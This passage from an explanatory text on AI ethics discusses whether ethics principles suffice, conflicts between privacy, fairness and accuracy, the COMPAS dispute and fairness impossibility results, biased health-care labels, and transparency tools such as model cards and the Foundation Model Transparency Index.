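| | Robustness | The system copes with unusual conditions and failed parts |
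| Who is accountable | Accountability and liability | Named people or firms answer for the results |
| | Human oversight and contestability | People can challenge and overturn decisions |

The layers are useful because success in one can hide failure in another. For example, an employer's hiring software might be fair on average and secure against hackers, while an applicant it wrongly rejects has nobody to complain to.

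Stanford HAI cites the EU guidelines and the OECD principles for every dimension except factuality, for which it cites only a framework from the US standards agency NIST. This gap is understandable because the EU and OECD texts first appeared in 2019, before chatbots that invent facts were widely used. Stanford HAI now lists environmental sustainability, which only 14 of the 84 early documents mentioned, as a separate dimension, but it does not do the same for dignity or solidarity.

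### Whether the principles are enough

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) is a satire that tests whether a system that meets the principles of fairness, accountability and transparency must be acceptable. Keyes, Hutson and Durbin pose as researchers helping an imaginary company turn old people into slurry. The company's software searches social media data for people with few social ties, uses photographs to pick out those who look over 60, and sends drones to collect them. The researchers improve the system by applying the three principles.

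The engineers begin with fairness. In a test on 900 images, the software selects 44.6% of white men who are not transgender, 33.3% of white women who are not transgender, and under 4% of every transgender or non-binary group. The engineers then add data on 3,000 more people, which brings the rate for every group to between 41.2% and 56.9%. The rate for white men who are not transgender is still 44.6%, so the software became fairer entirely by selecting more people from the other groups.

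To provide accountability, the researchers then have the drone give each person ten seconds to object to a human operator. Relatives can appeal for 30 days after the death, and if they succeed, the company offers them a replacement old person at a discount. For transparency, the drone tells each captured person which variables the software considered, such as the number of Christmas cards received, and how they scored on each.

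The argument has two premises: a system is ethical if it is fair, accountable and transparent, and this system is all three. The first premise fails because these qualities, though they may be necessary, are not enough. They concern how a system treats people while doing something, and leave open whether anyone should do it. Near the end, Keyes and colleagues set aside the satire enough to admit this, noting that their approach treats moral problems as faults of implementation and ignores whether murdering the elderly is wrong in principle.

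A defender of the principles could instead attack the other premise, and would be right that ten seconds with a drone is not serious accountability. But this doesn't answer the criticism of the principles, because the scheme would be unacceptable even with a year-long appeal and free lawyers.

The better defence is that Keyes and colleagues tested the mulching machine against only fairness, accountability and transparency. Sixty of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues reviewed contain a principle of avoiding harm, and the EU group's principles include both prevention of harm and respect for autonomy. The machine clearly violates these principles. This answers the satire well, and it gives companies good reason to distrust any ethics review that covers only those first three.

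The principle of avoiding harm works less well when people dispute the harm. Police can argue that number plate cameras prevent crime, and even the imaginary company claims to be preventing hunger. According to Jobin and colleagues, some guidelines call for avoiding harm under all circumstances, while others call for weighing risks against benefits. Anyone who weighs them has to decide whose losses count and whether some losses are beyond compensation, and the principle does not settle either question.

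Asking more people about their values may not help. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026), a sequel to the satire, proposes a language model that selects people for mulching according to whatever values its users hold. The paper mocks pluralistic alignment, the effort to fit AI systems to many sets of values rather than one. The model might mulch the elderly in one society and women or immigrants in another. Consultation is more useful when the people consulted can reject the whole project.

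### The comparison with medicine

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, makes the more practical criticism that AI development lacks four things that made ethical principles work in medicine. The principles in AI guidelines closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics, and many people take this as a good sign because medical ethics has had real influence on doctors.

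Medicine has a common aim, the health of the patient, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI development has no such common aim, because the supplier of hiring software, the employer and the applicants all want different things, and a company's main duty is to its shareholders. Doctors also face commercial pressure, and private companies develop many treatments, but Mittelstadt replies that strict regulation stops those pressures from overriding patients' interests. If so, regulation provides much of the protection that he credits to a common aim, and governments could regulate AI companies without waiting for developers and the public to want the same things.

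Medicine also has a long professional history, in which doctors worked out what good conduct requires. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, mostly covered professional conduct and doing patients good, and the profession only later gave weight to patients' own choices. Codes for software engineers are short and abstract by comparison. Developers also come from many disciplines and may never see the people their work affects.

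Medicine had inherited norms such as the Hippocratic Oath for centuries, but they did not prevent serious abuses. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the American Belmont Report of 1978 followed a study at Tuskegee in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Both documents set out explicit principles partly because the older tradition had proved inadequate, so principles can help to create professional norms as well as depend on them. Principles might also help AI developers form such norms, ideally without a comparable atrocity happening first.

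Hospitals have established ways of turning principles into practice. A doctor usually follows policies and precedents that ethics committees and professional bodies have worked out, rather than reasoning directly from a principle such as "respect autonomy". AI companies had no proven equivalent in 2019. Methods for building values into a design existed, but researchers had tried them mainly in universities, and they add costs that a company may not want to pay.

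The lack of methods matters because words such as "fairness" and "dignity" have several reasonable meanings. Two employers can agree that hiring should be fair while one wants equal selection rates and the other wants equal error rates, and it may be impossible to achieve both. Mittelstadt points out that agreement on a principle does not justify the particular rule someone derives from it, so each step from principle to rule needs its own argument.

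Companies now have more methods to choose from. Stanford HAI reports that in a 2025 survey, 36% of respondents named ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, as an influence on their responsible AI practices, and 33% named NIST's framework for managing risk. This only partly weakens Mittelstadt's premise, because a standard can influence how a company keeps its records without affecting the applicants it rejects.

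Finally, a negligent doctor can lose their licence and be sued for malpractice. The ACM can expel a programmer who breaks its code of ethics, but in most countries programmers need no licence, so they can keep working. Arguably, companies are a better place to look for accountability than individual programmers, because courts and regulators can penalise a company without licensing its staff. Mittelstadt accepts that data protection law already does some of this. He also recommends shifting the focus from professional ethics to organisational ethics, because developers can do only what their employers allow. His other proposals include licensing developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police.

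The four differences are real, and they support Mittelstadt's conclusion that principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI. That conclusion is modest, though, because principles do not guarantee ethical medicine either, even when backed by courts and licensing boards. His more interesting claim is that principles may have little effect on what AI developers do, which researchers can test.

### An experiment with a code of ethics

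*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The researchers asked each person to imagine being a lead developer at a new company. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM's code of ethics, saw a short version of the code, and could open the full text.

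Everyone then considered 11 dilemmas about matters such as collecting users' data, reporting problems and being honest with customers. For each, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. McNamara and colleagues compared the two groups' answers, corrected for the number of comparisons, and found no statistically significant difference on any dilemma, for either students or professionals.

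One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to pollute less when they detected an official test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code of ethics were willing to write test-evading software, as were 21 of the 56 who did not see it. The code made no visible difference, and it is worrying that two-fifths of experienced developers were willing to cheat a regulator, even in a hypothetical case.

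The experiment is weaker evidence against codes than it first appears. With only about 50 professionals in each group, it would usually miss an effect of ten percentage points. The comparison group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested whether a specific code adds anything to a general appeal to ethics. It measured what people said they would do after reading an unenforced code once.

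Research outside software engineering is divided on whether codes of ethics change behaviour. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis in which having a code made no measurable difference to how often people acted unethically, and codes worked only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. He also says that studies of codes in other fields found little effect, as the ACM experiment did. McNamara and colleagues, describing the same literature, list six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present and two that found no effect. Both papers cite a 1996 study by McCabe, Trevino and Butterfield, but Mittelstadt counts it among the studies that found little effect and McNamara and colleagues count it among the six that found an improvement. The evidence is too disputed to show that codes are useless.

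Later writers have tended to do so. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports the ACM result and says that several other studies support the idea that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions. The paper summarises earlier research, so it does not make up for the ACM study's small sample.

McNamara and colleagues did find that knowing about the Volkswagen scandal seemed to matter. None of the 19 students who recognised the story would have written the software, compared with 12 of the 44 who did not mention it. The study did not randomly assign students to know the story, so those who knew it may already have been more attentive to ethics. Still, teaching developers about real scandals takes few resources, and a proper trial would be easy to run.

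### When the principles conflict

The principles may conflict, even for a developer who wants to follow all of them. *Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) gives the example of accuracy and explainability, since a more accurate system may be harder to explain. Jobin and colleagues noticed that guidelines call for both larger, more diverse datasets to reduce bias and more control for people over their data. For example, an employer checking whether its software rejects good candidates from a small group has to find out who belongs to the group, and some candidates would rather not say.

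The best-studied conflict is between privacy and fairness. Differential privacy adds random noise during training so that outsiders cannot tell whether the data included a particular person. The noise reduces accuracy more for small groups. As a simplified example, if it changes each count of patients by about 10, the error is about 1% in a group of 1,000 but about 20% in a group of 50.

Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024), in *Quantifying the Trade-Offs Between Dimensions of Trustworthy AI*, tried to improve fairness, privacy, explainability and robustness one at a time on four sets of facial images, and measured how the others changed. Stanford HAI reports that differential privacy improved privacy on all four sets but reduced fairness, explainability and accuracy, with accuracy falling by up to 33 percentage points. Methods for improving fairness succeeded only on the set with the greatest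 demographic imbalance. Training on more varied versions of the images, which was meant to improve robustness, had the fewest bad side effects and also improved accuracy and explainability. The conflicts therefore depend a good deal on the method, so developers have reason to try several before concluding that one aim has to give way.

Stanford HAI also cites a comparison of 11 language models by Cecchini and colleagues (2024). GPT-4 scored highest for robustness, at 0.91 out of 1, while Llama 2 7B scored highest for avoiding toxic output, at 0.98. Mistral 7B did well on robustness but scored only 0.39 for avoiding toxic output. This is weak evidence that the two aims conflict, because different companies built these models and may have had different priorities. To show that one aim harms another, researchers need to change a single model and measure the effect on both aims, as Kemmerzell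 and Schreiner did.

*Empirical Analysis of Privacy-Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Wasif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines hospitals and banks that train a model together. In federated learning, each institution trains the model on its own records and shares only the resulting changes to the model. Those changes can still reveal information about individuals, so institutions may add noise to them. According to Stanford HAI, stronger privacy protection cut accuracy in detecting Alzheimer's disease from brain scans by 14.8 percentage points. In hospitals with less data, missed diagnoses rose by 21.4%.

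These figures come from a simulation in which Wasif and colleagues divided 4,320 brain scans among 50 institutions, an average of only about 86 each. Noise would do less damage in hospitals with thousands of scans. The researchers define fairness as similar performance across institutions, so a model could be fair in this sense and still work worse for women than for men in every hospital.

Making a model fairer can also weaken privacy. When Wasif and colleagues gave more weight to institutions for which the model performed badly, attacks to extract private information became more successful, especially where noise was the only protection. Mittelstadt notes that there is no universally accepted ranking of principles for such cases, so the hospitals would have to decide for themselves how many missed diagnoses to accept for a given amount of privacy.

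Encryption avoids much of this choice. Wasif and colleagues tested two methods that let institutions combine their results without revealing them to one another, and both kept performance more even than adding noise did. However, Stanford HAI reports that these methods needed two to three times as much computing power. The extra computing uses more energy, which makes them less sustainable, and the small hospitals that noise harms most may be the least able to pay for it.

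## Fairness and why its definitions conflict

Employers who agree that hiring should be fair may still disagree about which rates should be equal across groups, and better engineering will not always resolve that disagreement. Researchers have proved that no realistic system can satisfy all the common definitions of fairness at once when two groups differ in how often they have the trait it predicts.

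### Where bias comes from

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, in their 1996 article *Bias in Computer Systems*, called a computer system biased if it discriminates against some people both systematically and unfairly. By this definition, a faulty program that loses applications at random is not biased because its errors aren't systematic. Software that rejects applicants for surgeon jobs who lack a medical licence is systematic, but it isn't biased either, because rejecting them is not unfair.

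They distinguished three types of bias by origin. Preexisting bias comes from society, or from the people who commission and build the system, and exists before the software does. The recruiters who overlooked good candidates from a small group passed this kind of bias on to the model trained on their decisions. Technical bias comes from technical limits and design choices, such as an airline reservation screen that has room for only a few flights. Emergent bias appears once people use the system, usually because they differ from the users the designers had in mind. For example, a ranking model trained on applications from one country may reject good candidates in another, where qualifications have different names.

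How to fix a bias depends on where it comes from, since better training data will not correct a bias caused by a small screen. People use fairness metrics to measure how much bias there is, which an employer cannot tell from the source alone.

### Three fairness metrics

Suppose a tool flags some defendants as likely to reoffend. A true positive is someone it flags who reoffends, and a false positive is someone it flags who does not. A false negative is someone it does not flag who reoffends, and a true negative is someone it does not flag who does not reoffend. Each fairness metric compares a different proportion of these people between groups.

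| Metric | What must be equal between groups | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | The share of all people whom the tool flags | (true positives + false positives) ÷ everyone |
| Equal error rates | The false positive rate: the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags | false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives) |
| | The false negative rate: the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses | false negatives ÷ (false negatives + true positives) |
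| Equal predictive value | The share of flagged people who reoffend | true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives) |

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls these statistical parity, error rate balance and predictive parity. She thinks statistical parity, meaning equal selection rates, suits hiring and university admissions, where the law may require it, but finds it hard to justify when predicting crime. Judges have reason to want predictive parity, because a flag then means the same thing whichever group the defendant belongs to, while defendants who will not reoffend have reason to want error rate balance, which gives them the same chance of escaping a flag in every group.

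### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Its maker, Northpointe, labels scores of 1 to 4 as low risk and anything higher as medium or high. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, where courts mainly used them to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica matched the scores to public records to see who was arrested for a new offence within two years.

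ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts behind the following percentages, where a flag means a medium or high score.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged (selection rate) | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
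| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool had flagged Black defendants at nearly twice the rate of white ones. Among people who did reoffend, it was much more likely to have rated the white defendants as low risk.

Northpointe answered that the tool satisfied predictive parity. In both groups, about six in ten flagged defendants reoffended, so a flag was about equally predictive for each. Other critics of ProPublica found that COMPAS also passed a related test, calibration, which requires that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in each group.

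Both sets of figures can be right because they divide the same number of people by different totals. COMPAS flagged 805 Black defendants who did not reoffend. ProPublica divided that number by the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, which gives 45%. Northpointe's measure divides it by the 2,174 Black defendants whom COMPAS flagged, which gives 37%, slightly lower than the 41% for white defendants.

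The two sides also argued about method. Some critics said that ProPublica should have counted only higher scores as flags, but when ProPublica did so, it found that Black defendants were three times as likely as white ones to get a false high-risk rating. Northpointe complained that one analysis included people with less than two years of records, which lowered the tool's measured accuracy. ProPublica defended this in its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, saying that the statistical technique accounts for time. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, later reported an important error in the two-year datasets, which many researchers have used to test definitions of fairness. The exact percentages therefore deserve some caution, but the conflict between the metrics doesn't depend on them.

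### Why the metrics conflict

The conflict follows from a formula that connects four quantities within any group:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses.
- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags.

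In a group of N people, N × p reoffend, and the tool correctly flags N × p × (1−FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones. If PPV is 80%, for example, there is one wrong flag for every four correct ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the N × (1−p) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate, and N cancels out:

FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR)

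If two groups have the same predictive value and the same false negative rate, the last two factors are the same for both. The first factor depends on the base rate, so if the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too, unless the tool's flags are never wrong. Here is the calculation for two groups of 1,000 people, each with a predictive value of 80% and a false negative rate of 20%.

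| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged (80% of them) | 400 | 160 |
| All flags (80% are correct) | 500 | 200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The tool is four times as likely to flag someone who will not reoffend if that person is in group A rather than group B, although it is equally reliable for both groups by the other two measures.

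Any attempt to close this gap creates another problem. If the tool lowered group A's false positive rate to 5% while keeping the same predictive value, it could flag only 25 people wrongly and 100 correctly, so it would miss 400 of the 500 reoffenders. If it instead raised group B's rate to 20% by wrongly flagging 160 people, only half of its flags in group B would be correct, and a judge who knew this would have a reason to take a flag less seriously when the defendant came from group B.

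Northpointe's defenders can fairly conclude that unequal false positive rates do not prove that a tool treats people with the same record differently. But the formula shows only that some gap had to exist, so it is not a full defence of COMPAS. If COMPAS had missed the same 48% of reoffenders in both groups, with the predictive values unchanged, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 33%, which is still above the 23% for white defendants but much closer to it than the actual 45%. The rest of the gap arose because COMPAS flagged 72% of Black reoffenders but only 52% of white ones.

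Chouldechova also found that differences in age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge explained only part of the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and 1.7 times as high after adjusting for these factors.

### The result for risk scores

Many tools give a probability instead of a simple flag, so one might hope to avoid the conflict by dropping the cut-off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this does not work. They considered three conditions:

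- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who get a score of 30%, for example, 30% have the trait.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the trait get the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the trait get the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its members with the trait, and y the average score of those without it. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, so px + (1−p)y = p, which rearranges to y = [p/(1−p)] × (1−x). If two groups have the same x and y but different base rates, the equation can hold for both only when x is 1 and y is 0. Everyone with the trait then scores 100% and everyone else scores 0%, which is perfect prediction.

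The exceptions give developers little help, because nobody can predict crime perfectly and base rates often differ. Even where base rates are equal, the simplest way to satisfy all three conditions is to give everybody the same score, which is useless for making decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can nearly meet all three conditions only when it is close to one of the exceptions.

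The theorem applies to any way of assigning risk scores, including human judgement. A county that abandons COMPAS and lets judges estimate risk will face the same conflict, which will be harder to measure without recorded scores.

### Choosing a metric by the harm at stake

One response is to equalise, across groups, the rate of whichever mistake does the most damage. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) compares hiring with criminal justice. When software screens CVs, a wrong rejection ends an applicant's chances, whereas a wrong acceptance makes a little extra work for the employer. In court, a false positive can keep someone in jail who would not have reoffended. An employer might therefore equalise wrongful rejections, and a court might equalise false positives.

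Chouldechova calculates how that choice affects defendants. If everyone flagged went to jail and everyone else got a lighter penalty, Black defendants who do not reoffend would go to jail at about 1.9 times the rate of white defendants who do not reoffend, which is the ratio of the two false positive rates. If a flag instead led to drug treatment or help finding work, a false positive would do much less harm, and people might worry more about those the tool failed to flag.

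People who agree on this approach may still disagree about the harms. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender does between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. A court that accepts the higher figure will want to flag many more people, and most of the extra false positives may be in the group with the higher base rate. A crime and a month in jail also harm different people, so an average cannot settle how to weigh one harm against the other.

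Equal error rates may also require a different cut-off for each group. Chouldechova thinks letting the predictive value differ may be best in some cases, and her calculations suggest that even a small difference allows much more room to balance the errors. But with different cut-offs, two defendants with the same score could be treated differently because of their race, which many people regard as the plainest form of discrimination.

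### Questioning what the system predicts

All of these metrics compare a prediction with a recorded outcome, called the label, which may be as unreliable as the recruiters' shortlists were. COMPAS's label is a new arrest, which is not the same as a new crime. According to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If they catch offenders from one group more often, the groups' recorded base rates will differ more than their behaviour does, and policing will cause part of the conflict between the metrics.

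Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found a clear case of a bad label. American hospitals and insurers use commercial software to find patients who need extra care, such as a dedicated team of nurses. The researchers obtained one widely used product's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically.

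The software did not use race, and it was fair by one standard test. Its makers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care, and Black and white patients with the same score cost about the same. In the top 5% of scores, the average cost was $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. However, at the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, averaging 4.8 compared with 3.8.

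American hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Poorer patients may struggle to take time off work or reach a clinic even when they have insurance, and some doctors treat Black patients differently. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimates how ill Black patients are.

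Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fair threshold by replacing healthier white patients just above it with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. That widely quoted figure shows how large the disparity was, but retraining the software is unlikely to achieve it, because the simulation used patients' illnesses, which no model could predict exactly. When the researchers trained new models on different labels, the gains were smaller.

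| Label the model predicts | Black share of the highest-risk 3% | Share of all costs in that group |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients but made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than white patients. A label that combined health with cost cut this difference by 84%, to 7,758.

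This is a stronger reply than choosing between metrics, because the researchers found a cause and largely removed it, but it does not refute the impossibility results. Black patients in the sample were sicker on average, so base rates would still differ with a perfect label. Courts also have fewer alternative labels than hospitals, because doctors record diagnoses as well as bills, while nobody has a list of the crimes that the police never solved.

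### Looking at the whole institution

Selbst and colleagues object that even the right metric and label describe only the software. A tool may come with a promise that racial disparities will stay below some limit, but judges can follow its scores, ignore them or depart from them more often for some defendants than for others. In the worked example, suppose judges jail everyone the tool flags in group A but release half of those it flags in group B. The tool is unchanged, but among people who will not reoffend, 20% of group A and 2.5% of group B now go to jail, an eightfold gap instead of a fourfold one.

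In the health-care study, doctors could consider patients who fell below the automatic threshold, but their review corrected only a small part of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. Their share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health at each score had been chosen.

Selbst and colleagues also argue that fairness is partly about procedure, which comparing outcomes leaves out. Firing someone because of their race is illegal, while firing the same person for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is the same. American employment law treats a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as evidence of discrimination, but this does not settle the case. The employer can argue that its test is necessary for the job, and the applicant can reply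 that a less discriminatory test would work as well.

Ben Green, who studies information and public policy at the University of Michigan, develops this idea in his 2026 book *Algorithmic Realism*. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, he says people should judge an algorithm by its effects in the world, not by its scores for accuracy or fairness. He learned this on a project to predict which properties in Memphis needed investment. The city had no staff to maintain the website his team built, which soon stopped working, and no money to repair or demolish the buildings the model identified.

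The Memphis system was more useless than unfair, but the same reasoning applies to a fair score that judges ignore. Examining the institution takes longer than running a test, though, and rarely produces a figure that a regulator can compare between suppliers. Metrics are also still needed, since ProPublica found the gap in Broward County by calculating error rates. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026), a review of research on fair software, suggests that engineers accept the argument about context more readily than they act on it. The articles it reviewed mentioned fairness's dependence on context more often than any other challenge. Yet at least ten of them proposed ready-made fairness toolkits, and only two proposed finding out what fairness a particular project required.

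### When the system is a chatbot

A chatbot that helps people write letters or understand a diagnosis does not make a single yes-or-no decision. It has no false positive rate, because there is no agreed set of people it should have flagged.

Testers can ask the chatbot to make a decision, for example by rating the same CV under names that suggest different races or sexes. Any consistent difference in the ratings must come from the name. This method doesn't require base rates, so it avoids the impossibility results, but it detects only one kind of bias. The health-care software would have passed a version of this test because it never used race.

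Testers can assess open-ended writing by counting patterns across many answers. They might ask for 1,000 stories about a surgeon and record how many of the surgeons are women. They then have to decide whether the right share is half or the proportion of women among real surgeons, which is another form of the dispute about base rates.

A third approach is to compare how well the model works for different users. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models lost close to half their accuracy on a Slovenian test of commonsense reasoning when researchers ran it in a regional dialect instead of the standard language. On HELM Arabic, a set of Arabic-language tests, a model developed in the region scored higher than GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two general-purpose models from 2025.

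The Slovenian result is worrying because differing base rates cannot justify it. A commonsense question has the same answer in standard Slovenian and in dialect, so a better model could serve both groups equally well. If developers built a model for standard Slovenian and dialect speakers then began to use it, the result would be an example of emergent bias. The test does not show how much worse ordinary conversations go, since many dialect speakers can switch to the standard language when they type, though this requires extra work from them.

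Stanford HAI also finds that there is no standardised data for tracking progress on fairness over time, so a hospital or employer choosing a chatbot cannot rely on published scores to check whether this year's model is fairer than last year's.

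## Transparency and accountability

Transparency means disclosing information about an AI system, including that it is in use, what data it learned from and how well it performs. A hospital that wants to know whether a chatbot is fair, for example, depends on what the developer chooses to publish. Accountability means that a person or organisation must answer for what the system does, and faces consequences such as a fine or a lost contract if the answer is inadequate. Lists of principles often pair the two, but either can exist without the other.

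New York City's law on hiring software lets employers be transparent without being accountable. Since July 2023, they have had to publish a yearly audit showing whether their software selects some groups less often than others. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law, points out that the city set no limit on the disparity. An employer could publish an audit showing that its software selects Black applicants at half the rate of white applicants, keep using the software, and still comply. Other discrimination laws still apply, but someone has to bring a case to enforce them.

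The tutoring company iTutorGroup was held accountable for its hiring software even though it had disclosed nothing about it. The software automatically rejected older applicants, and one of them discovered this by reapplying with a later date of birth and getting an interview. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US workplace discrimination law, sued the company, which settled in 2023 for $365,000. Few rejected applicants would think to run such a test, so people who want accountability usually start by asking for disclosure.

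### Datasheets and model cards

Electronic components come with datasheets that describe their behaviour, test results and recommended uses. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that every training dataset should have one too. The dataset's creators answer questions, many of which *A Capability Maturity Model for Urban Dataset Meta-data* (2024) reproduces. They state why they made the dataset, who funded it, what each record represents, and whether the records are a sample from a larger set. They also state who collected the data and how much those people were paid.

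For the software that ranked job applications, the datasheet would state that each record is a CV with a note of whether recruiters shortlisted the applicant. This would make it harder to forget that the software learned to predict recruiters' choices rather than which applicants would do good work. If the datasheet also stated that every application came from one country, employers elsewhere would be warned that the software might work less well for them.

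A model card serves the same purpose for a trained model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced the nine-section card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), with examples for a model that detects smiles and one that detects abusive comments. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) says that before then, people mainly compared models by their performance on a whole test set. That kind of comparison hid the hiring software's errors with the smaller group.

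| Section | What the hiring software's card might contain |
|---|---|
| Model details | The supplier, version, date, type of model and a contact for complaints |
| Intended use | Deciding which applications recruiters read first, but not rejecting anyone automatically |
| Factors | Sex, age, ethnic group and the language of the CV |
| Metrics | The share of good candidates rejected, and the cut-off score |
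| Evaluation data | 1,000 past applications kept out of training |
| Training data | The same details for the applications used in training |
| Quantitative analyses | Results by group: 10% of good candidates rejected in group A and 50% in group B |
| Ethical considerations | Past applicants did not agree to this use of their CVs |
| Caveats and recommendations | The tests cannot detect good candidates whom the recruiters overlooked |

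An employer who read this card would learn about the problem before buying. However, the supplier writes the card, and nobody has to check it. Mitchell and colleagues also allowed developers who could not fully describe their training data to give minimal information, such as the mix of groups in it. The section on intended use can even protect the supplier at the applicants' expense. A supplier that has warned against automatic rejection can keep selling the software to employers who use it that way, and blame them for doing so.

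### What the largest developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much the developers of foundation models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products, disclose about their work. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving one point for each indicator that a company's disclosures satisfied. Of the 100 indicators, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and energy; 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities and risks; and 36 cover what happens after release.

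Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to submit reports. Of the 13 companies they scored, seven submitted reports. The researchers gathered information on the other six themselves, partly with AI agents whose findings they checked by hand. They also discussed the scores with companies, which could clarify their practices or disclose more.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
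|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 |

The 2025 edition appears to be the latest. IBM came first with 95, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. All three sell mainly to businesses, which can refuse to buy a model if the seller won't answer their questions. Anthropic was fourth with 46. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Without IBM, the average would have been 36.

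Changes in method make it harder to tell whether developers became more open in 2024 and then more secretive, as the averages suggest. In 2023 the researchers used only information that companies had already published. In 2024 they asked companies for reports, which disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. They revised the indicators for 2025, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* mentions this as a reason for caution when comparing the scores. They also added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which all scored below average. Without these three, the 2025 average would be about 46, so they account for less than a third of the fall.

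Wan and colleagues list six companies whose own scores also fell, by between 2 and 37 points. Meta and Mistral, a French developer, account for 66 of the 93 points lost. The scores may have fallen only because the new indicators were harder to satisfy. Better evidence of growing secrecy is that some companies stopped disclosing information they used to disclose. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it was one of the top scorers.

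The index measures what companies disclose, not how they behave. One indicator covers how developers pay the people who produce training data, where those workers live and what protections they have. A company that disclosed very low wages would earn the same point as one that disclosed generous wages. This is reasonable for a transparency index, but IBM's score of 95 is therefore not evidence that its models are fairer or safer than Anthropic's.

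Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model. A model trained on the test questions may score well without being able to answer new ones, so this omission makes published test results harder to trust.

Stanford HAI found that the developers of seven leading AI models had reported only five of 63 possible results on nine shared tests of responsibility. These tests include BBQ, which tests for social bias, and SimpleQA, which tests factual accuracy. Independent testing platforms do not fill this gap, because they mostly measure reasoning, coding and mathematics.

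### Why nobody knows how much harm AI causes

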